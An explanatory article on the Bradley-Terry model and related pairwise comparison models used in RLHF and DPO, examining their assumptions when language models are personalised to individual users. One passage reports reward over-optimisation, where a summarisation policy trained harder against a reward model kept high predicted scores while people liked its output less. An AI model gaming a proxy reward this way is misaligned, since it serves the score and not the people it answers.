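# Pairwise Comparison Models of Human Preference and Their Assumptions in Personalising Language Models

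## From comparing answers to training a language model

A pairwise comparison model is a statistical model that turns choices between two things into a score for each of them. In chess, for example, the gap between two players' ratings gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, apply the same idea to text. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A model uses many thousands of these picks to estimate how good people would find any answer, and the developers train the chatbot to write answers with high estimates. They usually use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and makes strong assumptions about how people choose. Those assumptions matter more when the aim is to please one person in particular than when it is to please people on the whole, though they matter in both cases.

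### One prompt, two answers

Suppose someone types "I didn't get the job. Should I ask them why?" and the chatbot drafts two answers. One, about twenty words long, says to email the recruiter this week, ask what would have changed the decision, and not argue with the reply. The other, four paragraphs long, opens with sympathy, points out that rejections often depend on things no candidate controls, gives the same advice, and ends with a draft email and some encouragement. Ana picks the short, blunt answer and finds the long one tiresome, while Ben picks the long, warm one and finds the short one cold. Neither has made a mistake, and each would probably make the same choice next week.

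Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses choices like Ana's as training data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to simulated robots and Atari games, with people choosing between video clips a second or two long. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, which nobody knew how to specify by hand, from about 900 choices made in under an hour. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), from OpenAI, used it to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, and this version of the method became standard for chatbots.

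The starting point is a network that has learned to predict the next word across a huge body of text. For any prompt, the network assigns a probability to every possible answer, and a rule that does this is called a *policy*. Ouyang and colleagues first had about 40 contractors write good answers, then trained the policy to imitate those answers on some 13,000 prompts. The resulting policy followed instructions passably.

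For each of about 33,000 further prompts, the policy produced several answers and a contractor ranked them. Ranking saves time because four ranked answers give six pairs, and nine give thirty-six. The researchers used these pairs to train a *reward model*, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, or score. They built it by replacing the last layer of a language model with one that outputs the score. Training adjusts the network so that the answer the contractor preferred in each pair scores higher than the other. If Ana is the contractor, the blunt answer's score goes up a little and the warm one's goes down, and the scores of similar answers move in the same directions.

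In the last step the reward model stands in for the contractors. The policy writes an answer to a fresh prompt, the reward model scores it, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. There is a catch, though, which is that the reward model is only reliable for the sort of answer it saw in training. So the algorithm works towards the score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

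reward = score − β × log(probability of the answer now ÷ probability at the start)

If training has made the warm answer ten times as likely as it was, the penalty is about 2.3 times β, a number that the developers choose. A high β keeps the policy close to the original model. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that the penalty stops the policy from collapsing into one kind of answer and keeps its answers within the range that the reward model was trained to score. They also found that people liked the summaries better after light training against the reward model. As they weakened the penalty and the policy trained further, people liked the summaries less while the predicted scores stayed high, and eventually the scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

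Within those limits, the method works very well. Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters.

Developers no longer rely only on the three steps of 2022. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes how they added direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model, and then reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics and code. By 2026 several laboratories were training a set of specialist models and merging them into one. But a computer cannot check whether an answer about a lost job should be warm, and Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that reasoning models trained on checkable tasks still go through large amounts of RLHF. Some developers now collect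 no comparisons of their own. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe, uses a reward model that others had already published, and warns that a higher score does not always mean a better answer.

### Why people compare answers instead of scoring them

Developers mostly don't ask people like Ana to mark an answer out of ten, partly because many prompts have no correct answer to mark against. Lambert, in the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. Most people could say which they like better, though far fewer could write a better one, and it isn't obvious what would make either poem worth seven out of ten.

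Scores also vary between people, so one person's seven is another's five, and the same person's standard may shift over an afternoon. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because they found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. They reported this from experience and did not quantify it. They did test whether a reward model learns better from comparisons or scores, using a computer to supply perfect feedback of both kinds. Comparisons worked much better on the simulated robots, probably because the true scores varied so much in scale. On the Atari games, neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

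A five-point scale is also coarse. *HelpSteer2-Preference*, which describes a dataset of both ratings and comparisons, notes that two answers can each score 3 for helpfulness even when one is preferable. The paper also reports that reward models were disappointing when trained on comparisons made by subtracting one answer's rating from the other's.

People often judge answers differently when they see them alone than when they see them side by side. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators rated answers from 1 to 7, once with each answer on its own and once with two answers side by side. Across 500 pairs, the two procedures gave inconsistent results about which answer was better 58% of the time. The researchers suggest that people attend to different qualities when they can see a rival answer. This is as much a reason to question comparisons as to distrust ratings made in isolation,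 because a chatbot user normally sees only one answer. If Ben likes the warm answer partly because the blunt one next to it looks rude, his pick is a poor guide to how he would feel about the blunt answer alone.

Comparisons also lose information, mostly about how strongly people feel. Ana may have been nearly indifferent while Ben strongly disliked one answer, yet each of them supplies one pick. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that this format omits the degree of preference and the reasons behind it. Some interfaces ask whether an answer is "much" or "slightly" better, but according to Lambert, almost everyone discards this grade before training and keeps only which answer won.

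Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, show how ignoring the strength of preferences can mislead. Suppose one chatbot corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and a rival has slightly nicer wording on two others. The rival wins two comparisons to one, but if the correction is worth 100 and each improvement in wording is worth 0.2, the first chatbot is better overall. To measure preference strength, they asked people how much they would pay to swap one answer for the other, and collected more than 25,000 such judgements. Their annotators said this took roughly 6 to 10% longer than simply choosing, so the extra time alone is a weak reason to leave strength out.

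### Utility, noise and lasting differences

The theory assumes that a person's choices between answers reflect the *latent utility* of each answer, an unobserved number that represents how much the person values it. A reward model is a network that uses those choices to estimate the person's utility, and its score is that estimate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, therefore calls the reward model a proxy rather than an absolute measuring device.

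Choices don't follow utility perfectly. People misread, get bored, click the wrong button, or compare two answers that are almost equally good. Variation in a person's choices that doesn't reflect any difference in what they value is called *noise*. Christiano and colleagues allowed for noise by assuming that one time in ten a person answers at random, however obvious the better clip is.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) offers a rare direct measurement of the noise in people's judgements of chatbot answers. Ten people judged the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart, with their earlier choices hidden the second time. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. Agreement was 74% where they had first called an answer "much" better and 59%, not far above chance, where they had said "slightly". A person who picks their true favourite four times in five, independently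 on each day, would also agree with themselves 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Ten people is a small group, and the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower, but a good deal of what looks like preference in such data seems not to last three days.

Ana and Ben differ in another way, because their disagreement would still be there after three days or three months. *Heterogeneity* means lasting differences like this between people's preferences. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) makes the same distinction. It treats disagreement that comes from inattention or unclear instructions as noise that developers should fix, and disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experience as signal that they should record.

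A single pick cannot show whether it reflects a person's taste or a slip. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The disagreements might be slips, real differences of taste, or, most likely, some of each. Asking several people about each pair, and the same person twice, would help to separate the two. To save money, the researchers had a single contractor judge most of the comparisons. With only one judgment per pair, we cannot distinguish Ana's considered taste for bluntness from a careless click.

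### One model for everyone, or a model for each user

Developers can use the same comparisons in two ways. The first is to train one model for everybody. In this *pooled fit*, they combine all the choices and fit a single reward model, ignoring who made each choice. OpenAI's researchers trained InstructGPT this way and acknowledged that it reflected the preferences of a particular group of mostly English-speaking contractors, who followed instructions OpenAI had written. They thought it impossible to train one system that fits everyone's preferences, and suggested that later models might adjust to the preferences of different groups.

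Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that if 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, a model trained on their pooled preferences will be direct, and will suit the 40% badly on every prompt where the difference matters. The paper also claims that pooling half-satisfies everyone and fully satisfies no one. These are different failures, because the first still gives the majority what they want, while the second gives both groups a compromise, such as a medium-length answer of medium warmth. Which one happens depends on how training combines the annotators' choices.

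A pooled fit can also have preferences that come from neither Ana nor Ben. Stiennon and colleagues had people edit summaries to improve them. When the edits made a summary shorter, human judges preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the larger of the two reward models scored it higher only 63% of the time, because it had learned a bias towards length. A policy trained on scores like these would drift towards Ben's answer, regardless of Ana's preferences.

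The other use is to learn what one user wants. Here the score depends on who is asking as well as on the prompt and the answer. A model that scores answers this way is called a *personal reward model*, and it can give the blunt answer a high score for Ana and a low one for Ben. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) follows the usual procedure. The researchers divide each user's comparisons in two, infer the user's taste from one part, and test whether the inferred scores predict the user's choices in the other. Developers can then use the scores to train a policy, or have an existing policy write several answers and show the user the highest-scoring one.

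Here, *personalisation* means adapting a policy to each user's preferences. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines the goal as one policy per user, each giving that user the best answers on average by that user's own standard. A single network can provide all these policies by adapting its answers to the information it receives about each user. The main obstacle is that each person gives very little feedback. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on tens of thousands of prompts, whereas Ana may compare only a dozen pairs. Most methods therefore also use feedback from other users with similar tastes. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) adds that new users arrive all the time, so a model has to infer each person's taste from a few past choices without being retrained.

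Knowing facts about a user is easily confused with knowing what kind of answer they prefer. A chatbot may know that Ben is a nurse with two children without knowing that he likes a kind word before the advice. The study with the three-day repeat was mainly about the use of such facts. Its 87 participants compared answers to their own past questions, one written with access to stored facts about them and one without. Under ordinary instructions, they preferred the answer with the facts 39% of the time and the answer without them 42% of the time, and otherwise called it a tie. When the researchers told the chatbot to use personal details wherever it could, participants preferred the answer with the facts 35% of the time and the one without them 49% of the time.

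### What the method takes for granted

All of this assumes that Ana has a single number for each answer. That number combines length, tone and accuracy, so it doesn't show what she thinks of each separately. If such a number exists, her choices shouldn't form a cycle. If she usually picks the blunt answer over the warm one, and the warm one over a third written as bullet points, she should also usually pick the blunt answer over the bullet points.

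Under the Bradley-Terry model, choices also depend only on the gap between two answers' scores. Two pairs with the same gap should produce equally consistent choices, even if one pair differs only by a comma and the other by a diagnosis. The odds of choosing the blunt answer over the warm one should also stay the same when the bulleted answer is shown beside them. For the comparisons to be useful, Ana's choice has to reflect what she values, not just what catches her eye in the few seconds she spends on it.

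Lambert thinks that essentially none of the classical conditions for a single utility hold in RLHF. People's preferences change during and after labelling, depend on how the question is asked, can form cycles when the answers are complicated, and have many dimensions that a single number can't capture. This is a lecturer's judgement, and it doesn't establish how much each failure matters, since a model can be wrong about people and still predict most of their choices.

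Fitting a single model to everyone's pooled comparisons requires a further assumption, and it is the strongest one. It assumes that everyone gives each answer the same score, so any disagreement must be noise. This assumption fails even with only two people, Ana and Ben.

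## How the Bradley-Terry model works and what it assumes

Even if we consider only Ana's choices and not Ben's, she doesn't always pick the same answer from a pair. A reward model therefore needs a rule that relates her choices to how much she values each answer. The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a fixed utility, adds a random amount to each utility whenever Ana chooses, and assumes she picks the answer with the higher total.

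### From utilities to probabilities

When Ana reads the blunt answer, her liking for it at that moment is its utility plus a random amount. The random amount might be positive because she is in a hurry, or negative because a word grates on her. The warm answer gets a random amount of its own, unrelated to the first. She picks the blunt answer when

utility of blunt + its noise > utility of warm + its noise

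How often this happens depends on the distribution of the noise. The Bradley-Terry formula follows from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. If an answer has utility u and Gumbel noise, the chance that Ana's momentary liking for it falls below some level x is

exp(−S × e^(−x)), where S = e^u

Call S the answer's strength. To find how often the blunt answer wins, take each level at which Ana's liking for it might land. Multiply the probability of landing there by the chance that her liking for the warm answer falls below that level, and add up the results. Multiplying the two exponentials adds the strengths together. Each product therefore equals the probability that a single Gumbel quantity, with strength S(blunt) + S(warm), lands at that level, times the constant S(blunt) ÷ (S(blunt) + S(warm)). The probabilities sum to one across all levels,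 so only the constant remains:

P(blunt over warm) = S(blunt) ÷ (S(blunt) + S(warm)) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(u(blunt) − u(warm)))

The last expression is the logistic function of the utility gap, usually written σ(gap). So the odds of picking the blunt answer are S(blunt) ÷ S(warm), and the logarithm of those odds is u(blunt) − u(warm).

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) recounts a rationale for Gumbel noise that Thompson and Singh gave in 1967. Suppose that an overall impression comes from many small stimuli. If the impression is their average, the noise is close to a normal distribution. If it is the strongest of them, the noise is, for many kinds of stimulus, close to a Gumbel distribution. The main attraction of Gumbel noise, though, is surely that it makes the probability of preferring one item to another a simple fraction. The survey also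 collects about two dozen other ways to derive the formula. One of them makes no assumption about noise and instead chooses the probabilities that add the least information beyond the number of wins each item has.

If the blunt answer has a utility of 2, the warm one 1, and the bulleted one 0, Ana picks blunt over warm with probability σ(1), or 0.73, and warm over bulleted with the same probability. She picks blunt over bulleted with probability σ(2), or 0.88. The odds are about 2.7 to 1 in each of the first two comparisons and 7.4 to 1 in the third, which is the product of the first two before rounding. Because odds multiply this way under the model, any two of the three probabilities determine the third.

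Adding 100 to utilities of 2, 1 and 0 would leave every gap, and therefore every probability, unchanged, so the zero point of the scale has no meaning. Doubling them to 4, 2 and 0 would change the probabilities to 0.88, 0.88 and 0.98. The size of the noise sets the unit, so a gap of 1 always means that the better answer wins 73% of the time. If Ana were tired and the noise in her choices doubled, the fitted gaps would halve even though she valued the answers exactly as before. The model treats consistency as strength of preference. If Ana mildly but reliably prefers British spelling, she will pick it nearly every time, and the model will give it a large advantage in utility.

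### Fitting utilities to choices

In practice, the utilities have to be estimated from recorded choices, usually by maximum likelihood, which finds the utilities that make those choices most probable. Suppose Ana compares the blunt and warm answers ten times and picks the blunt one seven times. If the blunt answer's utility exceeds the warm one's by d, the probability of that sequence of choices is σ(d)^7 × (1 − σ(d))^3. This probability is about 0.0010 when d is 0 and 0.0022 when d is 1. It peaks when d is about 0.85, where the predicted share of wins for the blunt answer matches the observed 70%.

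With more answers, the quantity to maximise is the sum, over all recorded choices, of

log σ(utility of the winner − utility of the loser)

If the likelihood has a maximum, each answer's expected number of wins there equals its actual number. There is no maximum if, for example, Ana picks the blunt answer ten times out of ten, because a larger gap always fits better and the estimate grows without limit. The estimates are finite only if, however we split the answers into two groups, each group contains an answer that has beaten one in the other group.

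The data used in reward modelling fall far short of this condition. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts them with data from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks whole chatbots. The leaderboard had 130 chatbots and over 1.7 million comparisons, so each chatbot took part in about 26,000. In reward modelling, each answer typically appears in only one comparison, so there are half as many comparisons as answers, far too few to estimate a separate utility for each answer. A reward model can still score them because each choice also changes the scores of similar answers, including ones nobody has compared. Sun and colleagues proved that such a model's predictions approach the true probabilities as data accumulate, provided that a true reward exists and is reasonably smooth. The proof also assumes that Ana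 chooses as the Bradley-Terry model describes.

### The model's relatives

Several models change one part of the Bradley-Terry model and keep the rest. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone described choices as comparisons between two noisy impressions, with normal rather than Gumbel noise. The two models usually give very similar fits. If both put the better answer's chance of winning at 73% for a score gap of 1, they differ by only a percentage point for a gap of 2. The relative difference is larger in the tails. For a gap of 4, the worse answer wins about 18 times in 1,000 with Gumbel noise and 7 times with normal noise.

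The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had developed the Bradley-Terry formula by the end of the 1920s to rank chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, after whom it is named, rediscovered it in 1952. Arpad Elo's chess ratings use the same curve on a different scale, where a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one, but they are updated after every game instead of being fitted to all the games together. The winner gains and the loser loses a fixed number of points multiplied by the probability the system had given to the other result. If that number is 32, a player rated 100 points above their opponent, who has a 64% chance of winning, gains about 12 points for a win and loses about 20 for a loss. Each update is a small step that increases the likelihood of the observed result. This method suits data that keep arriving and players whose strength changes.

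R. Duncan Luce's choice axiom of 1959 extends the formula from pairs to sets of any size. The probability of choosing an answer is its strength divided by the total strength of all the available answers. Given all three answers, Ana picks blunt 67% of the time, warm 24% and bulleted 9%. Adding the third answer leaves the odds of blunt against warm at 2.7 to 1, a property called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. The Plackett-Luce model gives the probability of a whole ranking by applying the axiom repeatedly, first to the full set and then to the answers that remain after each pick. Ana picks blunt first with probability 0.67 and then warm over bulleted with probability 0.73, so the chance that she ranks them in that order is 0.67 × 0.73, or about 49%.

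The psychologist Clyde Coombs introduced the ideal-point model in 1950. In this model, each person has a favourite position on a scale, and the closer an option is to that position, the higher its utility for that person. Ana's ideal answer might be thirty words long and Ben's two hundred. A reward model can learn a score for Ana that peaks at thirty words, but no single score can represent both people's preferences, because lengthening a thirty-word answer moves it away from her ideal and towards his.

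*Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) keeps one score per item but learns the curve that turns score gaps into probabilities from the data, requiring only that it never slopes downwards. Assuming the wrong curve can bias the scores. In simulations in *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026), one score in the Bradley-Terry fit was off by more than 0.16 on average when the noise was not standard logistic, whereas a method that did not assume a particular noise distribution had almost no bias. When the noise was standard logistic, the Bradley-Terry fit usually had the smaller bias. One of the non-standard distributions was also logistic and differed only in its spread, so some of the error under non-standard noise reflects the scores' unit of measurement rather than which items are better.

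### From utilities to a trained policy

To train a reward model, developers turn the likelihood upside down and minimise it as a loss. For each pair, the loss is

−log σ(score of the chosen answer − score of the rejected answer)

If the chosen answer's score is 1 higher than the other's, the loss is 0.31. If it is 1 lower, the loss is 1.31. Training raises the chosen answer's score relative to the other's, in proportion to the probability the model gave to the choice Ana didn't make, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. The model therefore learns most from the choices it predicted worst, including those Ana made by mistake.

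Adding a constant to the score of every answer to one prompt leaves this loss unchanged, so scores of 3 on one prompt and 5 on another don't show which answer is better. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) points out that developers therefore can't easily set a threshold above which an answer is good enough. A reward model may identify the best of ten drafts for Ana without indicating that all ten are bad. Comparisons between answers to different prompts would put the scores on a common scale. Sun and colleagues tried such comparisons and got better reward models, especially when the two answers to a single prompt were very similar. But their annotator was another reward model, which can compare a poem with a job-hunting tip as easily as it can compare two poems.

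The next step is to train the policy. The penalty for moving away from the starting policy, averaged over answers, is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, build on a known solution to this problem. The policy with the highest average score after the penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

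starting probability × e^(score ÷ β)

Suppose the starting policy is equally likely to write any of the three answers, and their scores are 2, 1 and 0. If β is 1, the trained policy writes the blunt answer 67% of the time, the warm one 24% and the bulleted one 9%. If β is 0.5, the blunt answer's share rises to 87%.

Rafailov and colleagues then ran the formula backwards. If the scores determine the best policy, a policy also reveals the scores for which it would be best:

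score = β × log(probability now ÷ probability at the start) + a constant for the prompt

The constant is hard to compute, but the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between two scores, so the constant cancels. Substituting the rest into the reward-model loss gives the loss for direct preference optimisation, or DPO:

−log σ(β × log(chosen now ÷ chosen at the start) − β × log(rejected now ÷ rejected at the start))

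Here "chosen" and "rejected" are the probabilities that the policy gives to the two answers. Developers can train the policy directly on this loss, without having it write new answers during training. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that this method worked at least as well as existing ones for sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue.

DPO still relies on the Bradley-Terry assumptions, because it uses the policy in place of a reward model. It also assumes that the policy can represent any set of probabilities. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example of what can happen when this second assumption fails, which can be adapted to Ana. Suppose a policy has a single parameter, which shifts probability between the blunt and warm answers and barely changes the probability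 of the bulleted one. Nearly all the data compare warm with bulleted, and warm usually wins. DPO can make the warm answer more likely than the bulleted one only by taking probability from the blunt answer, Ana's favourite. Her average utility ends up lower than before training, even with unlimited data that follow the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. Fitting a reward model first and then optimising the policy would shift probability towards the blunt answer instead. A language model has billions of parameters, so the example shows that the failure is possible but not that it is common. In the paper's experiments on real language models, though, a version of DPO that corrects for the problem consistently matched people's preferences better.

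### When no set of utilities fits

Three answers have three pairwise probabilities but only two independent gaps between their scores. In general, n answers have n(n − 1)/2 probabilities, which the model has to match using n − 1 independent gaps (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). A hundred answers have 4,950 probabilities but only 99 independent gaps. The model can match all the probabilities only if Ana's choices follow a very regular pattern.

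Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, show that the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly when, for every three answers, the log-odds of the first over the second, the second over the third and the third over the first add up to zero. In the worked example, the sum is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. Preferences that run in a circle break this rule, but so can preferences with a consistent order. Suppose Ana picks blunt over warm 73% of the time and warm over bulleted 73% of the time, but blunt over bulleted only 75% of the time. Her sum is about 0.9, because the model requires the last figure to be 88%. Wills and colleagues show that a larger network doesn't help, since the problem comes from giving each answer a single score, however flexibly the network computes it.

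What does training learn in that case? Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, begin with the data and assume nothing about utilities. Each record consists of a prompt, a winner and a loser. A Bradley-Terry model can represent the preferences in the records exactly when each answer to a prompt has a positive number h such that, for any two answers that someone has compared,

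(how often A beats B) ÷ (how often B beats A) = h(A) ÷ h(B)

The researchers also identify a way of producing data that the Bradley-Terry model fits exactly. For each prompt, someone draws the winner from one pile of answers and independently draws the loser from another. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in the winners' pile to its frequency in the losers' pile. Conversely, any preferences that fit the model could have been produced this way, even if they weren't.

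Some developers do build datasets like this, with a good model writing the winners and a poor one writing the losers. The fit is then excellent, but the score measures which model probably wrote an answer, and it reflects Ana's taste only if the piles were sorted by her taste. Pukdee and colleagues also suggest that the Bradley-Terry model may well be wrong for the data if someone writes the winner by editing the loser, because the two are then far from independent. However, testing for independence is difficult with whole texts.

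When the Bradley-Terry model can't represent Ana's preferences exactly, the fit minimises the KL divergence between her actual choice probabilities and the predicted ones, averaged over pairs and weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. The result therefore depends on which pairs she compares most often. Ana's actual probabilities are 73%, 73% and 75%. If she compares each pair equally often, the closest fit predicts 67%, 67% and 81%. If she compares blunt with bulleted ten times as often as each of the other pairs, it predicts 64%, 64% and 76%. The gap between blunt and warm shrinks from 0.72 to 0.57, although her preferences haven't changed.

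Pukdee and colleagues tested the theory on two sets of simulated preferences, one that followed the model and one altered so that it didn't. As the data grew from 128 comparisons to about 131,000, the scores in both cases approached the same target. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the preferences followed the model, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 when they didn't. More data brings the fit closer to the model's best approximation of the altered preferences, but doesn't remove the error in that approximation.

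The choice of pairs to compare also affects accuracy on real data. The same researchers trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them all on general-purpose instructions. The two datasets that concentrate on safety gave accuracies of 74% and 75%, a third gave 78%, and the dataset that supplied the test pairs gave 82%. By the researchers' measure, the safety comparisons carried the least information about the test pairs. Another reward model labelled the test pairs, so these accuracies measure agreement with that model, not with people.

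### Whether the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues reply that the probabilities hardly matter, because developers want a reward model to find the best answer. Any score that puts the answers in the right order will do that, even if it changes the sizes of the gaps between them. Ana gets the blunt answer whether the scores are 2, 1 and 0 or 2, 0.1 and 0. A reward model therefore needs only what they call order consistency, and the Bradley-Terry loss is just one way of getting it. They propose a simpler method, which is to split up the pairs, train an ordinary classifier to predict whether an answer is a winner or a loser, and use its output as the score.

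They compared the two methods in more than 12,000 runs, with six language models and two datasets. The training labels came from other reward models, with artificial errors added that became rarer as the gap in reward between two answers grew. In each test, a policy generated 500 answers to each prompt, and the reward model selected one. The classifiers generally selected better answers than the Bradley-Terry models. The Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, a lower error rate than in most human data.

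The argument is sound when a personal reward model is used to pick one of several finished drafts, which is one of the main uses of such a model. If the only objection to the Bradley-Terry model is that it has the wrong noise curve, the objection matters little for this use.

Training a policy depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order, because the formula for the best policy contains the scores themselves. With β at 1 and equal starting probabilities, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the warm answer a 24% share, while scores of 2, 0.1 and 0 give it 12%. The sizes also matter when choosing between always writing the warm answer and tossing a coin between the blunt and the bulleted ones. The two options are equally good on average with the first set of scores, but the coin toss is much better with the second. Sizes matter across prompts too, as in the earlier example where a medical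 correction was worth far more than two improvements in wording.

Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, works out which changes to the reward scores leave the trained policy the same. If developers fix how far the policy may move from its starting point, they can add a constant to all the scores for a prompt, or multiply every score on every prompt by the same positive number, without changing the policy. Stretching some gaps between scores more than others generally does change it. Kallus notes that a method which gets only the direction of each gap right will train the policy on a reward that ranks every pair as the true reward does, but may still lead to a different policy.

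Developers can still learn the relative sizes of the gaps without knowing the noise curve. If Ana picks blunt over warm as often as warm over bulleted, the two gaps are equal whatever the curve's shape, provided the same rising curve applies to both pairs. With enough varied comparisons, developers can work out all the gaps up to a common unit. To do this, they need to know how often she picks each answer, which a ranking alone leaves out. Kallus tested methods based on this idea on simulated choices. DPO did well when the noise was logistic. As the noise moved away from that shape, DPO's average reward fell, while the best of the new methods stayed ahead of it throughout. An experiment on a small language model gave similar results, but it had only four repeats and used computer-generated preferences, and Kallus advises reading the results qualitatively.

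Both Kallus and Sun and colleagues assume that each answer has a true utility and that Ana's choices become more reliable as the gap in utility between two answers grows. If that assumption fails, even the estimated order of the answers can be wrong. Suppose she picks blunt over warm 55% of the time, blunt over bulleted 60%, and warm over bulleted 95%, perhaps because those two answers are easy to compare point by point. Her order is blunt, warm, bulleted. But if she compares every pair equally often, the warm answer wins 70% of its comparisons and the blunt one about 58%, so a Bradley-Terry fit and a classifier trained on wins will both rank the warm answer first.

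### The assumptions one by one

The noise curve is probably the least worrying of the assumptions for anyone who only wants to choose between drafts, though statisticians give it much of their attention. The other assumptions concern whether a utility exists, whose it is, and whether the choices reveal it.

| Assumption | What would violate it |
|---|---|
| Each answer to a prompt has a single utility for Ana | She usually picks blunt over warm, warm over bulleted, and bulleted over blunt |
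| Her utilities stay the same while she makes comparisons | After twenty warm answers in a row, she can't stand warmth |
| Her choice probabilities depend only on the utility gap | She always spots a slightly better wording, but wavers between two very different answers with the same gap |
| The noise has the Gumbel shape, so odds multiply along a chain | She picks blunt over warm 73% of the time, warm over bulleted 73%, and blunt over bulleted only 75% |
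| The noise is equally large for every answer | She misjudges long answers more often than short ones |
| The odds between two answers don't depend on what else is on offer | A second warm answer takes picks from the first warm answer and none from the blunt one |
| Each choice is independent of her other choices | She picks the answer on the left because the left one was better last time |
| The selection of pairs has nothing to do with how much she likes the answers | The app asks for a comparison only after she complains |
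| Her pick reflects what she values | She skims both answers and picks the one that looks more thorough |
| Everyone has the same utilities (for a pooled fit) | Ana picks the blunt answer every time and Ben the warm one |

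## Transitivity and preferences that run in a circle

Suppose Ana usually picks the blunt answer over the warm one, the warm one over the bulleted one, and the bulleted one over the blunt one. No set of scores can represent this cycle, because each answer would have to score higher than itself. Cycles are probably the best-known objection to the Bradley-Terry model, but they have several causes, and some disappear once the model accounts for who made each choice.

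### Weak, moderate and strong transitivity

Preferences without cycles are transitive. Since people don't choose the same way every time, psychologists state transitivity in terms of probabilities and distinguish several strengths of it. Say Ana picks blunt over warm 60% of the time and warm over bulleted 80% of the time. The table shows how often she should then pick blunt over bulleted under each strength of transitivity.

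| Condition | Rule | Blunt over bulleted |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | At least half the time | 50% or more |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | At least as often as the smaller of the two figures | 60% or more |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | At least as often as the larger of the two figures | 80% or more |
| Bradley-Terry | The log-odds add up | 86% |

Anyone who meets one of these conditions also meets those above it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, odds of 1.5 to 1 and 4 to 1 multiply to 6 to 1, or 86%. A figure of 81% or 95% would violate the model but satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. The odds also multiply along longer chains. If each of five answers beats the next 60% of the time, the model requires the first to beat the fifth 84% of the time, whereas strong stochastic transitivity allows any figure from 60% upwards.

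Strong stochastic transitivity is enough for picking the best of several drafts. If blunt usually beats warm, the condition implies that blunt does at least as well as warm against any third answer. So when every pair is compared equally often, blunt wins at least as many comparisons overall, and a Bradley-Terry fit ranks it at least as high. Moderate stochastic transitivity does not guarantee this. In the earlier example, Ana's choices met the moderate condition, but the fit wrongly ranked the warm answer first.

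### Cycles in one person's choices

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky set out to produce cycles of preference using five gambles. The first offered a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00. Each of the others cut the prize by 25 cents and raised the chance by 1 in 24, so the last offered an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. Participants saw the chances as slices of a wheel, without numbers, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to win. People tended to pick the bigger prize when choosing between neighbours, but the better chance when choosing between the first gamble and the last, where the difference in chances was obvious, and this completed the cycle.

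Eight people judged each pair 20 times. Tversky had selected them from a group of 18 because a trial session suggested that they would choose this way, so the experiment is evidence that such cycles can happen but provides little evidence of how common they are.

The same thing could happen with drafts of an answer. Suppose each revision adds one useful detail and ten words. Ana prefers each revision to the one before because she hardly notices ten extra words, but after a dozen revisions she would rather have the original. A system that learned only from comparisons between neighbouring drafts would lead her to an answer she likes less than the first.

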